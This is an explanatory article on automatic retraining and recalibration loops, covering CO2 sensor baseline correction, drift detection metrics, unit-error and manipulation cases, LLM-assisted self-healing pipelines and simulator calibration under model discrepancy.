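# Automatic retraining and recalibration loops: what can go wrong when drift is corrected without human review

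## What is an automatic retraining loop?

An automatic retraining loop is software that compares a deployed model's predictions with incoming data and changes the model when the two diverge. Companies run such loops on fraud detectors, sales forecasts and recommendation systems. Engineers run similar loops on simulators of industrial plants and on measuring instruments, where the process is usually called recalibration. Both groups use the word "drift" for a growing mismatch between a deployed model and the world it describes. In ordinary maintenance, a person decides that a model is out of date and approves its replacement. A retraining loop automates the decision and often the approval too.

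One of the smallest examples hangs on the wall of many classrooms and offices.

### A sensor that corrects itself

The common type of carbon dioxide sensor shines infrared light through a small chamber of air and measures how much gets through. As the lamp and detector age, the readings drift, so many of these sensors have a routine that manufacturers call automatic baseline correction. In the version Senseair describes, the sensor takes its lowest reading from an eight-day period, compares it with 400 parts per million (ppm), the assumed level in fresh air, and slowly shifts its zero point to reduce the difference. The reasoning is that most buildings empty out at some point in a week, and the air inside then settles to roughly the outdoor level.

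The rule makes an accurate sensor wrong in a room that never gets that fresh, such as a control room staffed day and night where the true level never drops below 600 ppm. The lowest reading of the period is 600, so the sensor fails its check, and the rule treats the extra 200 as drift and moves the scale down by 200. The display then shows 400 when the air holds 600, and 1,000 when it holds 1,200. The next period's lowest reading is 400, so the sensor passes that check and every later one while reading 200 ppm too low.

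That result is calculated from the published rule, not measured. Senseair describes the shift as slow, so the error would presumably build up over several periods. Senseair warns that the routine "will not work" in a constantly occupied space and advises owners to turn it off there and calibrate every two to three years. In its guide *Do CO2 sensors need (re)calibration?*, Sentera, another manufacturer, asks for at least 15 minutes of outdoor-level air every seven days. Sentera's sensors also collect several minimum values and run a "statistical self-check" before they correct anything. That check seems unlikely to help in the control room, where the minimums would all be near 600 and would look like good evidence of drift even though none had occurred.

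Senseair argues that it hardly matters if the true baseline is 450 ppm rather than 400, because ventilation control depends on the difference between indoor and outdoor air. This holds as long as the lowest reading really was outdoor air, which it was not in the control room. *Low-Cost CO2 Sensors* (Honan, Garvey and colleagues, 2026), a study of monitors for Irish schools, cites a European limit for classrooms of 550 ppm above the outdoor level. That limit is 950 ppm if outdoor air is at the 400 ppm the correction rule assumes. The miscorrected sensor would read 950 when the air held 1,150, which is 750 above the assumed outdoor level. The study also gives a global mean of 426 ppm for 2024, so even in a building that airs out every night, the correction rule would make an accurate sensor read about 26 ppm too low.

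Popoola, Cicuta and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating low-cost NDIR CO2 for atmospheric observation in rural settings*, ran low-cost sensors beside a laboratory-grade reference analyser on a Cambridge rooftop and at a nearby farm. On some sensors, the automatic correction had introduced sudden steps in the readings. In the example they show, the typical error (root mean square) was 19.9 ppm with the step and 4.7 ppm after they removed it. For comparison, carbon dioxide at the city site varied by about 15 ppm over a day. They attribute the steps to temporary dips in the readings, which can look like drift. For instance, these sensors read low when air pressure falls, so a correction made during low pressure is wrong once the weather changes.

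The mechanism is the same as in the control room, but the correction goes the other way, because the routine Popoola and colleagues describe acts when readings are below 400 ppm. Not every unit showed the fault, and outdoor conditions differ from those in a stuffy room. A master's thesis from Tallinn, *CO2 andurite mõõtevigade ja andmetöötlusalgoritmide mõjuanalüüs õhukvaliteedi ja kasutusaegade hindamisel* (Aljas, 2024), is closer to the indoor case. Aljas analysed a year of data from 56 classrooms whose sensors had built-in baseline correction and a stated accuracy of ±30 ppm. Some sensors had baselines near 250 ppm, at least 150 ppm below the level in outdoor air. A false downward correction would produce readings this low once the room was aired out, but so could other faults, and other sensors read too high by about as much.

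The routine can still be a good choice. *VentQsys*, which describes a low-cost monitoring system for classrooms, adopts it as the simplest option because classrooms are empty at night, and accepts some loss of accuracy. Researchers who know that the assumption fails switch the routine off, as *Development of Low-Cost Soil Flux Chamber for CO2 Release Measurement* reports for a closed chamber that never gets fresh air. Problems arise when someone installs a sensor in a room where the assumption fails and then doesn't check it.

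### The parts of the loop

Larger systems have the same structure with more parts. A monitor computes a number, called the signal, that measures how well the system matches observed data. A trigger starts an update, usually when the signal crosses a threshold, and the update changes the model. The changed model must pass a test, called a gate, before deployment, the step that puts it into service. If an update proves bad, a rollback restores an earlier version.

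In symbols, let θₜ be the model's parameters at time t and Dₜ a window of recent data. The monitor computes a score, with higher meaning worse:

sₜ = M(θₜ, Dₜ)

The trigger fires when sₜ > τ, where τ is the threshold. The update looks for the parameters that give the smallest loss L (the total penalty for errors) on the recent data:

θ′ = argmin L(θ; Dₜ)

If the candidate θ′ passes the gate, θₜ₊₁ = θ′. If it fails, θₜ₊₁ = θₜ and the old model stays in use. Rollback sets the parameters back to some earlier θ. This requires that someone saved the earlier version and that something other than the gate detected the problem.

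*Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (Alenezi, 2026) describes the source of the data as a distribution Pₜ that changes with time. A model that met every threshold at release can therefore fail later even if nobody has changed the code, the data or the parameters. The paper also defines how reliable a gate is when it tests models on a finite sample. A gate is statistically sound at level δ if the chance that it accepts a model it should reject is at most δ. This gives weaker protection in a loop than in a single release, because a loop repeats the test. With δ at 5 per cent, if a faulty update process produced one bad candidate a day, each tested on a fresh sample, a bad model could still enter service about every 20 days.

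The carbon dioxide sensor is an example of this loop with a single parameter, the zero offset θ. Dₜ is the last eight days of readings, and the signal is the gap between the lowest reading and 400. The update chooses the offset that closes this gap. The loop has no gate and no rollback, and the monitor scores the update by the same gap, so the score improves regardless of the true carbon dioxide level.

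### Signal and target

The sensor's owner wants a small gap between the reading and the true concentration. This gap is the target, and the signal only approximates it. In the control room, the correction reduces the signal from 200 to 0 but widens the gap from 0 to 200.

For a predictive model, the target is usually something like the expected loss over Pₜ, the distribution of cases the model is about to face. No loop can compute this, because most of those cases have not happened yet and many will never get a verified outcome, so the loop optimizes the signal instead. This is usually harmless. In a classroom that empties every night, a lower signal generally means a more accurate sensor. But when the assumption connecting the signal to the target fails, improving the signal may no longer improve the target, and nothing the loop measures would reveal the failure.

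An outside measurement can reveal a false correction. Popoola and colleagues could see the false steps because the correction routine could not adjust their reference analyser. An anchor is a trusted measurement of this kind, which the loop is not allowed to correct and which does not depend on the system being corrected. Agreement among the devices themselves is a poor substitute. Honan and colleagues put 23 sensors side by side and corrected each towards the median of the group, which cut the disagreement (root mean square error against that median) by 27 per cent. They point out that a bias shared by many sensors would also bias the median. They found no sign of a strong shared bias, but one would have been hard to detect without a reference instrument in the room.

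The same separation appears in a complete loop that runs a laboratory incubator without a person. *Integration of the MAPE-K Loop in Digital Twins* (Feng, Gomes and colleagues, 2022) describes the incubator, a styrofoam box with a fan, a heater and temperature sensors, and its digital twin, a simulator of that particular box kept up to date with its sensor data. The simulator has four free parameters, two for how much heat the parts store and two for how fast heat passes between them and out of the box. The monitor is a Kalman filter, a standard method for blending a model's forecast with measurements. When the filter's estimate and the measured temperature differ by more than a threshold, the software waits to confirm that the gap persists, gathers data, refits the simulator's parameters, uses the refitted simulator to work out a new heating schedule and sends the schedule to the box. It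 then pauses before monitoring again.

The researchers triggered this by opening the lid, first in simulation. The loop refitted the simulator and ran the heater at full power because heat was escaping. When they closed the lid, the hot heater released its stored energy into the sealed box, and the air peaked at about 68 °C, against a target of 41 °C. Yet in the same run, the estimated temperature came back into line with the measured one both after the lid was opened and after it was closed. Judged by this signal, the loop had worked well. Feng and colleagues fixed the overshoot by capping the heating time, a limit they based on their knowledge of the box rather than on the fit to data. With the cap in place, the loop also worked on the physical incubator.

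### Kinds of update, kinds of drift

Recalibration adjusts a few parameters of an existing model or simulator so that its output matches data, as with the sensor's offset, the incubator's heat coefficients or the digital twin of an oil refinery. Retraining fits a model again, wholly or in part, on newer data: a shop that refits its sales forecast every month on the past two years of sales is retraining. The newer data can also consist of people's reactions to the model's own output, as with the coding model in the code editor Cursor. Online learning makes a small change after every observation. A spam filter that shifts its weights slightly each time a user marks a message works this way, and its update is a single step down the slope of the loss ℓ on the newest example (xₜ, yₜ), with a step size η:

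θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇ℓ(θₜ; xₜ, yₜ)

Online learning updates the model after every observation, so it needs no separate trigger. Fully testing each small update would rarely be practical, so an operator who wants a gate has to save versions at intervals and test those.

Data drift is a change in a model's inputs. For example, the patients scored by a hospital's risk model may get older after a retirement village opens nearby, while the risk at any given age stays the same. Concept drift is a change in the relation between the inputs and the outcome, such as when a new treatment halves the risk at every age. In the notation above, with x for the inputs and y for the outcome, data drift is a change in Pₜ(x) and concept drift is a change in Pₜ(y | x). Both can happen at once. Statistical tests can detect data drift from the inputs alone, but direct evidence of concept drift requires outcomes, which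 can take years for a loan or a cancer.

The false corrections in the carbon dioxide sensors fit neither description, because the air in the control room and the relation between the air and the instrument had both stayed the same. The corrections were false because the rule was based on a wrong assumption about the room.

### How much is left to a person

Automatic retraining loops differ most in how much they do without a person. In the least automated form, the monitor raises an alert and a person decides what to do, if anything. In a more automated form, the system retrains the model by itself but deploys it only after someone has examined and approved it. This approval step is a human checkpoint. In the most automated form, the system both retrains and deploys the model by itself, and a person learns of the change from a log or a notification, if at all.

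Commercial tools offer these as settings. DataRobot's *Retraining*, a page in the documentation for its model-management product, says a retraining run can start on a schedule, from daily to every three months, or when the model's accuracy status or data drift status falls. The product can then only save the new model to a registry, add it as a "challenger" that runs alongside the model in service for comparison, or request a replacement as soon as the new model exists. DataRobot recommends the last option for high-frequency cases such as daily replacement. Whether a reviewer must approve the replacement depends on the approval policy, which can vary with the deployment's owners and importance, and which may have been set long before the new model existed.

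DataRobot's default is the challenger, which leaves the final step to a person. Carbon dioxide sensors, by contrast, often ship with automatic correction already on. *Environmental Measurement and Control System for Animal Health Research Using Arduino* notes that its sensor did, and so did the units with the false steps in the study by Popoola and colleagues. This default makes sense for a cheap device, because nobody is going to review a wall sensor's weekly correction. But it leaves the buyer to decide whether the correction rule suits the room, and the buyer may not know that the rule exists.

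### Why operators automate

The simplest reason to retrain or recalibrate is that models and instruments go out of date. *Long-Term Assessment of a Set of CO2 Concentration Sensors* (Serrano Lapuente, Herrada and colleagues, 2022) followed the sensors in a Spanish office building for 14 years without periodic calibration. Individual sensors ended up between 2 and 301 ppm away from a better reference instrument. The spread among them was as low as 19 ppm in 2010 and reached 101 ppm in 2021, although it fell from 92 ppm in 2018 to 60 ppm in 2020. The building's operators replaced broken sensors during the study, so the figures reflect both ageing and changes of equipment.

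Other evidence is more mixed. *A Review of Gas Measurement Practices and Sensors for Tunnels* describes research in American shopping malls that found substantial errors in infrared sensors but no association between a sensor's age and its accuracy. Aljas summarises a year-long laboratory test in which some models aged noticeably and others not at all. Popoola and colleagues saw no baseline drift in the units that ran with the correction off, though those deployments lasted only about a month each. Uncorrected sensors seem to be wrong often, but there is weaker evidence that they get steadily worse, which is the assumption behind slow automatic correction.

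Learned models decay for a different reason. Their parameters stay fixed after training while the world changes, so they decay faster when the things they model change faster. Malware detectors decay quickly because attackers change their methods on purpose, and a detector that does well on this month's files can do poorly on next year's. A model of something governed by stable physics may not need retraining for a long time. An operator who retrains every week just because models generally decay is guessing at the rate for that particular model.

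Scarce labour is perhaps the stronger argument for automatic correction. Senseair's calibration interval for sensors without it is two to three years, so a school system with 56 classrooms would need 19 to 28 calibrations every year. This work tends not to get done. The mall research found that most sensors had never been recalibrated after leaving the factory. The realistic alternative to automatic correction is therefore often no correction, and a rule that is right in most rooms can easily be better than that. A company with hundreds of deployed models and only a few people who understand them is in much the same position.

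Speed is another reason to automate retraining. A fraud model that misses a new kind of theft loses money every day until someone replaces it. In the physical incubator experiment, Feng and colleagues left the lid open for only about 15 minutes, and in that time the loop refitted the simulator and changed the heating. An engineer would have needed much longer to do this by hand. But a loop can also act too soon. In an early simulated run, it had gathered too little data after the lid closed, so it fitted the wrong parameters and switched the heater off altogether, and the box could not reach its target temperature. Feng and colleagues fixed this by making the loop wait longer.

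## Does a drift alarm mean the model should be retrained?

A drift alarm alone doesn't mean the model should be retrained. The loop that ran the laboratory incubator refitted its simulator whenever there was a lasting gap between the simulator and the thermometer. That was appropriate when the lid was open, but if the thermometer had slipped out of the box, the loop would have fitted the box's heat coefficients to the temperature of the laboratory air. Any loop that retrains whenever an alarm goes off has this weakness. The alarm means that a measurement has changed, and retraining helps only if the change reflects a real change in the world and the new data describe the world correctly.

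### What the triggers measure

Some triggers compare a model's current inputs with those in a reference sample, usually its training data. Banks often use the population stability index, or PSI. An analyst sorts an input into k bins and compares each bin's share of the reference sample (qᵢ) with its share of the current data (pᵢ):

PSI = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Suppose half of a lender's applicants used to earn less than €30,000 a year and half earned more. If the split moves to 70/30, the PSI is 0.2 × ln(0.7/0.5) − 0.2 × ln(0.3/0.5), or about 0.17. At 80/20 it is about 0.42. A common rule of thumb, discussed in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023), treats values below 0.1 as stable and values above 0.25 as a substantial shift, so only the 80/20 split would trigger an alarm. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library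 of data-quality measures for medical AI, puts the upper cut-off at 0.2. A 73/27 split scores 0.23, which would trigger an alarm at the 0.2 cut-off but not at 0.25. The choice of cut-off matters in a system like the prototype in *SmartMLOps Studio* (Jin, Su and Zhu, 2025), which flags a model for retraining at 0.25 and can deploy the new version without manual intervention.

Neither cut-off accounts for the number of records. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, ran five detectors for 30 simulated days on census data in which nothing changed. With ten bins, a threshold of 0.2 and 50 records a day, PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days. With 150 records a day it did so on about 12 days, and with 200 on fewer than two. These false alarms come from sampling noise. By a standard approximation, chance alone gives an average PSI of about (k − 1)/n for k bins, n current records and a large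 reference sample, which is 0.18 for ten bins and 50 records. Engineers who get false alarms every day soon start to ignore them.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, raised false alarms on less than one day in 30 at every batch size Singh tried. That rate looks too low, because at the 5 per cent level Singh used, a single test should raise a false alarm on about 1.5 days in 30, and a monitor that tests 14 inputs should do so more often. With very large samples, by contrast, significance tests pick up differences too small to matter.

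A drop in measured accuracy is better evidence, but measuring accuracy requires known outcomes. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, a lender takes on 100 customers with an average default risk of 5 per cent and must wait 12 months to see whether about five of them default. Even if the model were exactly right, there would be eight or more defaults about one time in eight by chance. Some outcomes are never known, such as whether the applicants a bank rejected would have repaid. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) treats accuracy computed only on cases with known outcomes as a biased estimate and proposes a correction.

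When outcomes arrive late, software can estimate accuracy in the meantime. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) compares methods for doing this, the simplest of which averages the model's confidence. If a classifier gives its chosen answers an average probability of 0.9, the estimated accuracy is 90 per cent. This works only if the model's confidence has not become less reliable. KubeDojo's *Drift-Triggered Auto-Retraining Loop*, part of an engineering course, accepts such an estimate as a reason to start training a replacement, but not to deploy it.

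### One alarm, several causes

Operators use input drift as a stand-in for performance because outcomes are often missing, according to *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 works. But input drift doesn't identify its cause. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 94 studies, gives the example of a shop's churn model, which predicts which customers will leave. Page visits from younger users suddenly drop. A marketing campaign for older shoppers may have temporarily skewed the traffic, in which case the right response is to wait. A competitor's sale may have changed what younger users do, which calls for retraining. Or a change in the data format may have corrupted the records, in which case the data pipeline needs repair. The table extends the example to alarms on visits in general.

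| Cause | Example | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Broken pipeline | An app update stops logging some visits | Repair the logging and keep the bad records out of training |
| Changed population | The shop gains many older customers, who browse less | Check accuracy on the new group, and retrain if the old data held few people like them |
| Changed relation | Customers now browse at a rival too, so few visits no longer mean the same thing | Retrain on data from after the change |
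| Season | Visits fall every August | Compare with last August and keep the model |
| Manipulation | Bots imitate loyal customers to collect discounts | Block the bots and remove their records |

Seasonal drift is hard for an automatic loop to handle because retraining lags behind it. For example, a model refitted to August's data goes into service in September. The model's own decisions can also cause drift.

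Some cases don't fit neatly into any row. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a credit model that treats more than two credit enquiries in two months as a sign of high risk. A new lender enters the market and makes a credit enquiry on everyone in the population for its own marketing. Everyone's count rises by one, and many people exceed the limit although nobody has become a worse risk. They say stability measures cannot distinguish this from a real change in the customers.

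The cause matters even to someone who only wants to know how well the model is doing. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, simulated two reasons for a fall in recorded activity at a music streaming service. In one, users really listened less. In the other, a join (the step that matches users to their listening records) failed and filled in zeros. They then estimated a churn model's F1 score without using current outcomes. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision, the share of flagged customers who do leave, with recall, the share of leavers whom the model flags. Importance weighting gives more weight to old cases that resemble the current inputs, which assumes that users with a given recorded activity are as likely to leave as before. Optimal transport pairs each current record with an old one and carries the old outcome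 over, which assumes that the records changed but the outcomes did not. The average errors were:

| What happened | Assume F1 is unchanged | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The join failed | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method did well when its assumption held. When both things happened at once, it was better to assume that nothing had changed.

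Manipulation is the hardest cause of drift to handle, because the manipulator may want the model to be retrained. A fraud ring might make hundreds of small purchases at the kind of shop it plans to rob, using cards it controls, and pay every bill. The share of purchases at such shops would rise and set off the alarm. The retrained model would learn that these purchases are honest, as they have been so far. Leest and colleagues note in their survey that a failed data check may point to poisoned data, but here every record would pass. The only warning would be the unexplained change itself, and a loop that retrains on every alarm would respond by training on the ring's purchases.

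### Retraining on a unit error

A courier company predicts delivery times with a single parameter, three minutes per kilometre. After an app update, half the phones send distances in miles. A 10-kilometre trip from one of these phones is recorded as 6.2, so the model predicts 19 minutes for a trip that takes 30. The average recorded distance falls by 19 per cent, which triggers the drift alarm, and the loop refits the model to the new records.

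If both groups of phones make similar trips, the least-squares fit is 3.51 minutes per recorded unit. The new model predicts 22 minutes for the 10-kilometre trip if the phone sends miles and 35 if it still sends kilometres, a case the old model got exactly right. But the mean squared error on the recent records has dropped by 28 per cent, so a gate that compares the two models on those records accepts the new one. If the loop also adopts the recent records as its reference sample, the distribution alarm stops too. The correct response was to convert the miles to kilometres and keep the old model, which would have removed the error entirely.

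If every phone had switched to miles, retraining would have seemed to work. The model would have learned 4.83 minutes per unit and predicted every trip correctly until somebody repaired the app. It would then have predicted 48 minutes for the 10-kilometre trip.

A similar outage happened at Google. According to ACM Queue's *The Morning Paper*, the model trained every day on the previous day's queries, and a data request began failing for some of them, returning the error code −1 instead of a value. *One Shot Learning 7*, a commentary on the case, points out that −1 is a valid integer, so the code could be mistaken for data. The model got somewhat worse but didn't collapse, and the error would have entered each new training batch until someone found it.

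The obvious safeguard is to check the data before training. KubeDojo advises halting training if an input's PSI exceeds 0.2 and its share of missing values has also jumped, and assuming a data fault until someone shows otherwise. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023), a paper on automatic data checks at Meta, reports that new batches in large datasets almost always contain some corrupted inputs. Halting for every corrupted input would therefore leave stale models in service, but a check that is too lax lets broken models through.

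### Harmless drift and silent failures

The size of a drift alarm is a poor guide to how much the drift harms the model. In a twelve-week simulation of the streaming service, Leest and colleagues introduced five data faults. In week 6, the join that supplies user profiles failed for a substantial share of users, but repairing it would have improved the model only slightly. By week 12, the data on listening activity had been growing stale, but refreshing it would have lowered the F1 score, because the loss in recall would have outweighed the gain in precision.

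It is more worrying when drift does harm without raising an alarm. The new treatment that halves the risk at every age would make every prediction twice as high as it should be, but the PSI of the patients' ages would stay at zero. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) lists this as a blind spot of input monitoring in general. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) shows it in an experiment that gradually changed how one variable in a simulated dataset was generated from the others. The classifier's precision fell substantially, but two standard tests on that variable never reached alarm level.

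Even a monitor with outcome data can miss harm if it tracks the wrong measure. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes a study of seven models that predicted acute kidney injury over nine years. The models continued to rank patients by risk about as well as before, but their predicted probabilities drifted away from the actual rates. A trigger based on ranking would not have fired, even though doctors would have been seeing inaccurate risks.

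### Diagnosis before repair

Rauba, Kacprzyk and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Healing Machine Learning*, argue against any adaptation that ignores the cause of the drift, because every fixed response contains an assumption. Retraining is based on the assumption that a model fitted to the latest batch will do better than the current one, and going back to an old model on the assumption that the old conditions have returned. In their counterexample, a sensor malfunction scrambles 80 per cent of the recorded outcomes in a single batch, and retraining is worse than doing nothing.

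Their alternative puts a diagnosis between the monitor and the repair. The diagnosis ζ assigns a probability to each possible reason for the drop in performance. A policy π proposes actions in the light of those probabilities, and a test selects the action a whose resulting model fₐ has the lowest expected loss:

a ~ π(· | ζ), a* = argmin E[ℓ(fₐ(x), y)]

An ordinary retraining loop chooses its response without considering a diagnosis of why the model degraded. In an example from Rauba and colleagues, a diabetes model has degraded, and the diagnosis assigns a probability of 95 per cent to data-quality problems, 3 per cent to concept drift and 2 per cent to overfitting. One proposed action is to delete impossible values, such as ages above 200, and then retrain. Rauba and colleagues use the entropy of these probabilities as a proxy for the quality of the diagnosis. This measure rewards certainty,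 so a diagnosis that assigned 100 per cent to the wrong cause would get a perfect score.

The H-LLM prototype gives a large language model a statistical summary of the data before and after the change. The language model suggests causes with evidence, for instance that a negative insulin reading points to data-entry errors, and proposes repairs. The software tests each repair on a sample from after the change and adopts one only if it performs better than making no change. This rule also limits the damage from false alarms.

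In their main experiment, Rauba and colleagues took simulated diabetes data, changed the relation between the patients' characteristics and the disease, and corrupted some of the values at the same time. With 5 per cent of the values in two columns corrupted, the unchanged model was 44 per cent accurate, a newly trained one 70 per cent and H-LLM's 93 per cent. With eight corrupted columns, the figures were 45, 50 and 68 per cent. With two corrupted columns, retraining without a diagnosis was much better than leaving the model unchanged, because the relation really had changed.

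In another experiment, they multiplied some inputs in five public datasets by a constant, much as a unit error would, while the outcomes arrived late. Retraining barely helped. On the poker data, it raised accuracy from 48 to 49 per cent, whereas H-LLM detected and reversed the corruption and reached 70 per cent. On the airline data, H-LLM reached only 56 per cent, compared with 53 per cent without retraining.

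These results support diagnosis, but the conditions favored H-LLM because the faults were of a kind it could find and undo. None of the four rival methods in the main experiment cleaned the data first, so a fixed cleaning rule might have produced part of the gain. H-LLM's diagnoses were also weakest when the corruption was subtle, which is when an operator needs them most. The test stage requires a representative sample from after the change, which is hard to get when outcomes arrive late.

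Later systems have kept automated repair, though not always the diagnosis. *KC-Agent* (Bravo-Rocca, Guitart and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model agent that first tries a remedy that worked on similar-looking drift. If that gains too little, the agent makes small changes one at a time and reverses any that don't raise the score. On five datasets, two of simulated jet-engine wear and three synthetic, it averaged 76.8 per cent accuracy, 2.4 per cent better than the closest of the rival agents the paper highlights. The paper also proves that the score can never end up lower than it started, but only for the data that the agent receives. In the courier example, moving from 3 to 3.51 minutes per unit improves that score, so the guarantee would hold even though half the predictions went from right to wrong.

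Some systems still diagnose the cause of a problem before trying to fix it. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) applies this approach to language-model agents that use software tools. When faults were deliberately introduced, agents that classified the cause before choosing a remedy completed 98.8 per cent of their tasks, compared with 94.5 per cent for agents that only tried again. *Agentic Self-Healing for Data and AI Pipelines* (2026) adds an approval step between diagnosis and repair, where a policy determines whether a person must confirm the action.

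### Retraining as a repeated choice

Valli and Ji (2026), in *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining*, concentrate on timing. Their system, DARE, chooses at every batch of data between deferring and fine-tuning, which here means one further training step on the newest batch. It learns to choose with LinUCB, an algorithm that estimates the payoff of each action from the current drift and performance readings xₜ:

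aₜ = argmaxₐ ( θ̂ₐᵀxₜ + α √(xₜᵀAₐ⁻¹xₜ) )

The first term is the estimated reward from action a. The second is a bonus for actions the algorithm has rarely tried in similar conditions, and α sets the size of the bonus. The reward is the recent change in F1, minus penalties for computing time and for updating at all, plus a small amount for deferring when drift is low.

The main benchmark is a stream of 120,000 flights in batches of 200, where the model predicts which flights will arrive more than 15 minutes late. Valli and Ji ran each rule with six random seeds:

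| Update rule | Batches with an update | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every tenth batch | 9.9% | 0.172 | 0.509 |
| Drift above a threshold for three batches | 11.5% | 0.155 | 0.500 |
| LinUCB | 1.6% | 0.207 | 0.506 |

LinUCB spent 88 per cent less time on updates than the ten-batch schedule and 85 per cent less than the threshold rule. It also had a higher F1 than a schedule that updated about as rarely, at every 64th batch, so the gain did not come only from updating less often. Delaying the outcomes by up to ten batches hardly changed how often LinUCB updated.

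The underlying model, however, is hardly worth maintaining. Balanced accuracy averages the hit rates on late and punctual flights, so guessing or always giving the same answer scores 0.5. About 17.5 per cent of the flights were late, so predicting "late" for every flight would give an F1 of about 0.30, well above every rule in the table. LinUCB's advantage may largely reflect a model that predicts "late" more often, since its recall was 60 per cent against 48 for the ten-batch schedule. The baseline with no retraining scored zero even on balanced accuracy, so it can't show how a properly trained model would have performed without retraining.

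In a more informative side experiment, Valli and Ji changed the reward given to LinUCB. It made about 169 updates and reached an F1 of 0.18 when rewarded for gains in plain accuracy, but made about eight updates and reached 0.23 when rewarded for gains in F1. Most flights are punctual, so plain accuracy mainly rewards correct predictions about those flights. Valli and Ji also report that a drift threshold tuned on the flights did not transfer reliably to their second benchmark, on electricity prices. DARE has no action for repairing data, so it could only have delayed the wrong response to the courier company's miles or carried it out.

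### How far automated diagnosis has come

Automated diagnosis is most promising where the pipeline logs its own operation. The 2026 method of Leest and colleagues uses logs of whether each join succeeded, how old each piece of data was and which software version computed it. When the logs indicate a fault, the method reproduces it in old data with known outcomes, reweights those data to resemble the current users and runs the model on them. It can then estimate the model's current performance and how much each repair would improve it. In the churn tests with missing data, the average error in estimated F1 was 6.8 points, compared with 11.2 for assuming no change and 9.9 for importance weighting.

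In week 9 of the streaming simulation, the method correctly ranked fixing a fault in monetary units as the most valuable repair. Without the reweighting, it would have rated that repair as slightly harmful. But the method missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the churn rate almost doubled for reasons that no log recorded.

Statistics can also help separate data drift from concept drift once outcomes are available. In its test runs, the monitor in *What Changed?* (2026) raised no false alarms, missed no drift, and identified the type of drift every time, but with a delay of 500 to 1,650 samples. A busy website would collect that many quickly, but a lender with a few hundred loans a year would need years, plus the year it takes to learn each loan's outcome.

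None of these experiments tests whether deliberate manipulation can be diagnosed, and most of the evidence comes from faults that researchers introduced themselves. Leest and colleagues gave their method a complete or partial list of the faults present, but did not test it with a wrong diagnosis. A wrong diagnosis could do as much harm as no diagnosis. If prices in a country really rose fivefold, a system that mistook the increase for a unit error would divide them by five and remove the change from the model's input.

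## Can fitting a simulator to the data make it less true?

Fitting a simulator to data can make it less true even when the measurements are sound and the drift is real. A simulator uses equations to predict what a physical system will do, and many of its parameters stand for real quantities, such as how fast heat leaves a box. When the equations leave something out, no parameter values match reality everywhere, so fitting moves the parameters away from their real values to compensate. This makes the simulator a less accurate description of the system, even though it matches the recent data better.

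Statisticians write an observation zᵢ, taken at input xᵢ, as the sum of three parts:

zᵢ = η(xᵢ, θ) + δ(xᵢ) + εᵢ

The first part is the output of the simulator η with parameters θ. The middle part, δ, is the model discrepancy, which is the difference between reality and the simulator's output that remains even with the best parameter values. The last part is measurement noise. In *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, O'Hagan (2014) describes calibration without δ as very common and seriously flawed, because simulators are always imperfect.

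### A machine with one parameter

Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) illustrate the flaw with a simple example, an imaginary machine that turns effort x into work. The simulator is a straight line through the origin, βx, where β is the machine's efficiency. The real machine loses some work to friction, and the share it loses grows with the effort:

ζ(x) = 0.65x / (1 + 0.05x)

At very low effort the losses vanish and the curve has a slope of 0.65. The efficiency therefore has a definite true value, even though the simulator has the wrong shape. O'Hagan gives the slopes that result from fitting the line to noisy observations of the real machine, with standard deviations in brackets:

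| Observations | Effort 0.1 to 2 | Effort 0.1 to 4 | Effort 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
| 31 | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
| Unlimited | 0.605 (0) | 0.565 (0) | 0.529 (0) |

Over the range 0.1 to 4, increasing the observations from 11 to 91 barely changes the estimate but cuts its standard deviation by more than half. The true slope is three standard deviations from the estimate with 11 observations and more than six with 91. With unlimited data, the estimate would converge to 0.565 with no remaining uncertainty. The one good estimate in the table, 0.656 from 31 observations at low effort, is due to chance noise, and the estimate gets worse with more data.

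If an engineer uses the 91-observation fit to predict the work at an effort of 6, outside the range of the data, the line gives 0.571 × 6 = 3.43. The real machine delivers 3.9/1.3 = 3.0, so the prediction is 14 per cent too high, and the error is about six times the fit's estimated uncertainty. At an effort of 20, the line would give 11.4 and the machine would deliver 6.5.

The true slope does even worse here. It predicts 3.9 at an effort of 6, which is 30 per cent too high, because the straight line leaves out friction. A loop that selects parameters by prediction error would therefore be correct, by that measure, to choose 0.571 over 0.65. The harm comes when somebody treats the fitted number as the machine's efficiency, for example when deciding whether the machine needs an overhaul.

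An automatic loop could also treat a change in how people use the machine as a change in the machine itself. If operators moved from light work (0.1 to 4) to heavy work (2 to 6), the old line would predict too much, the monitor would report a gap, and the loop would refit the slope from about 0.565 to about 0.529. The log would then show a 6 per cent loss of efficiency in a machine that had not worn. In machine-learning terms, the loop would have treated data drift as concept drift. When the light work resumed, the loop would record a recovery that had not happened either.

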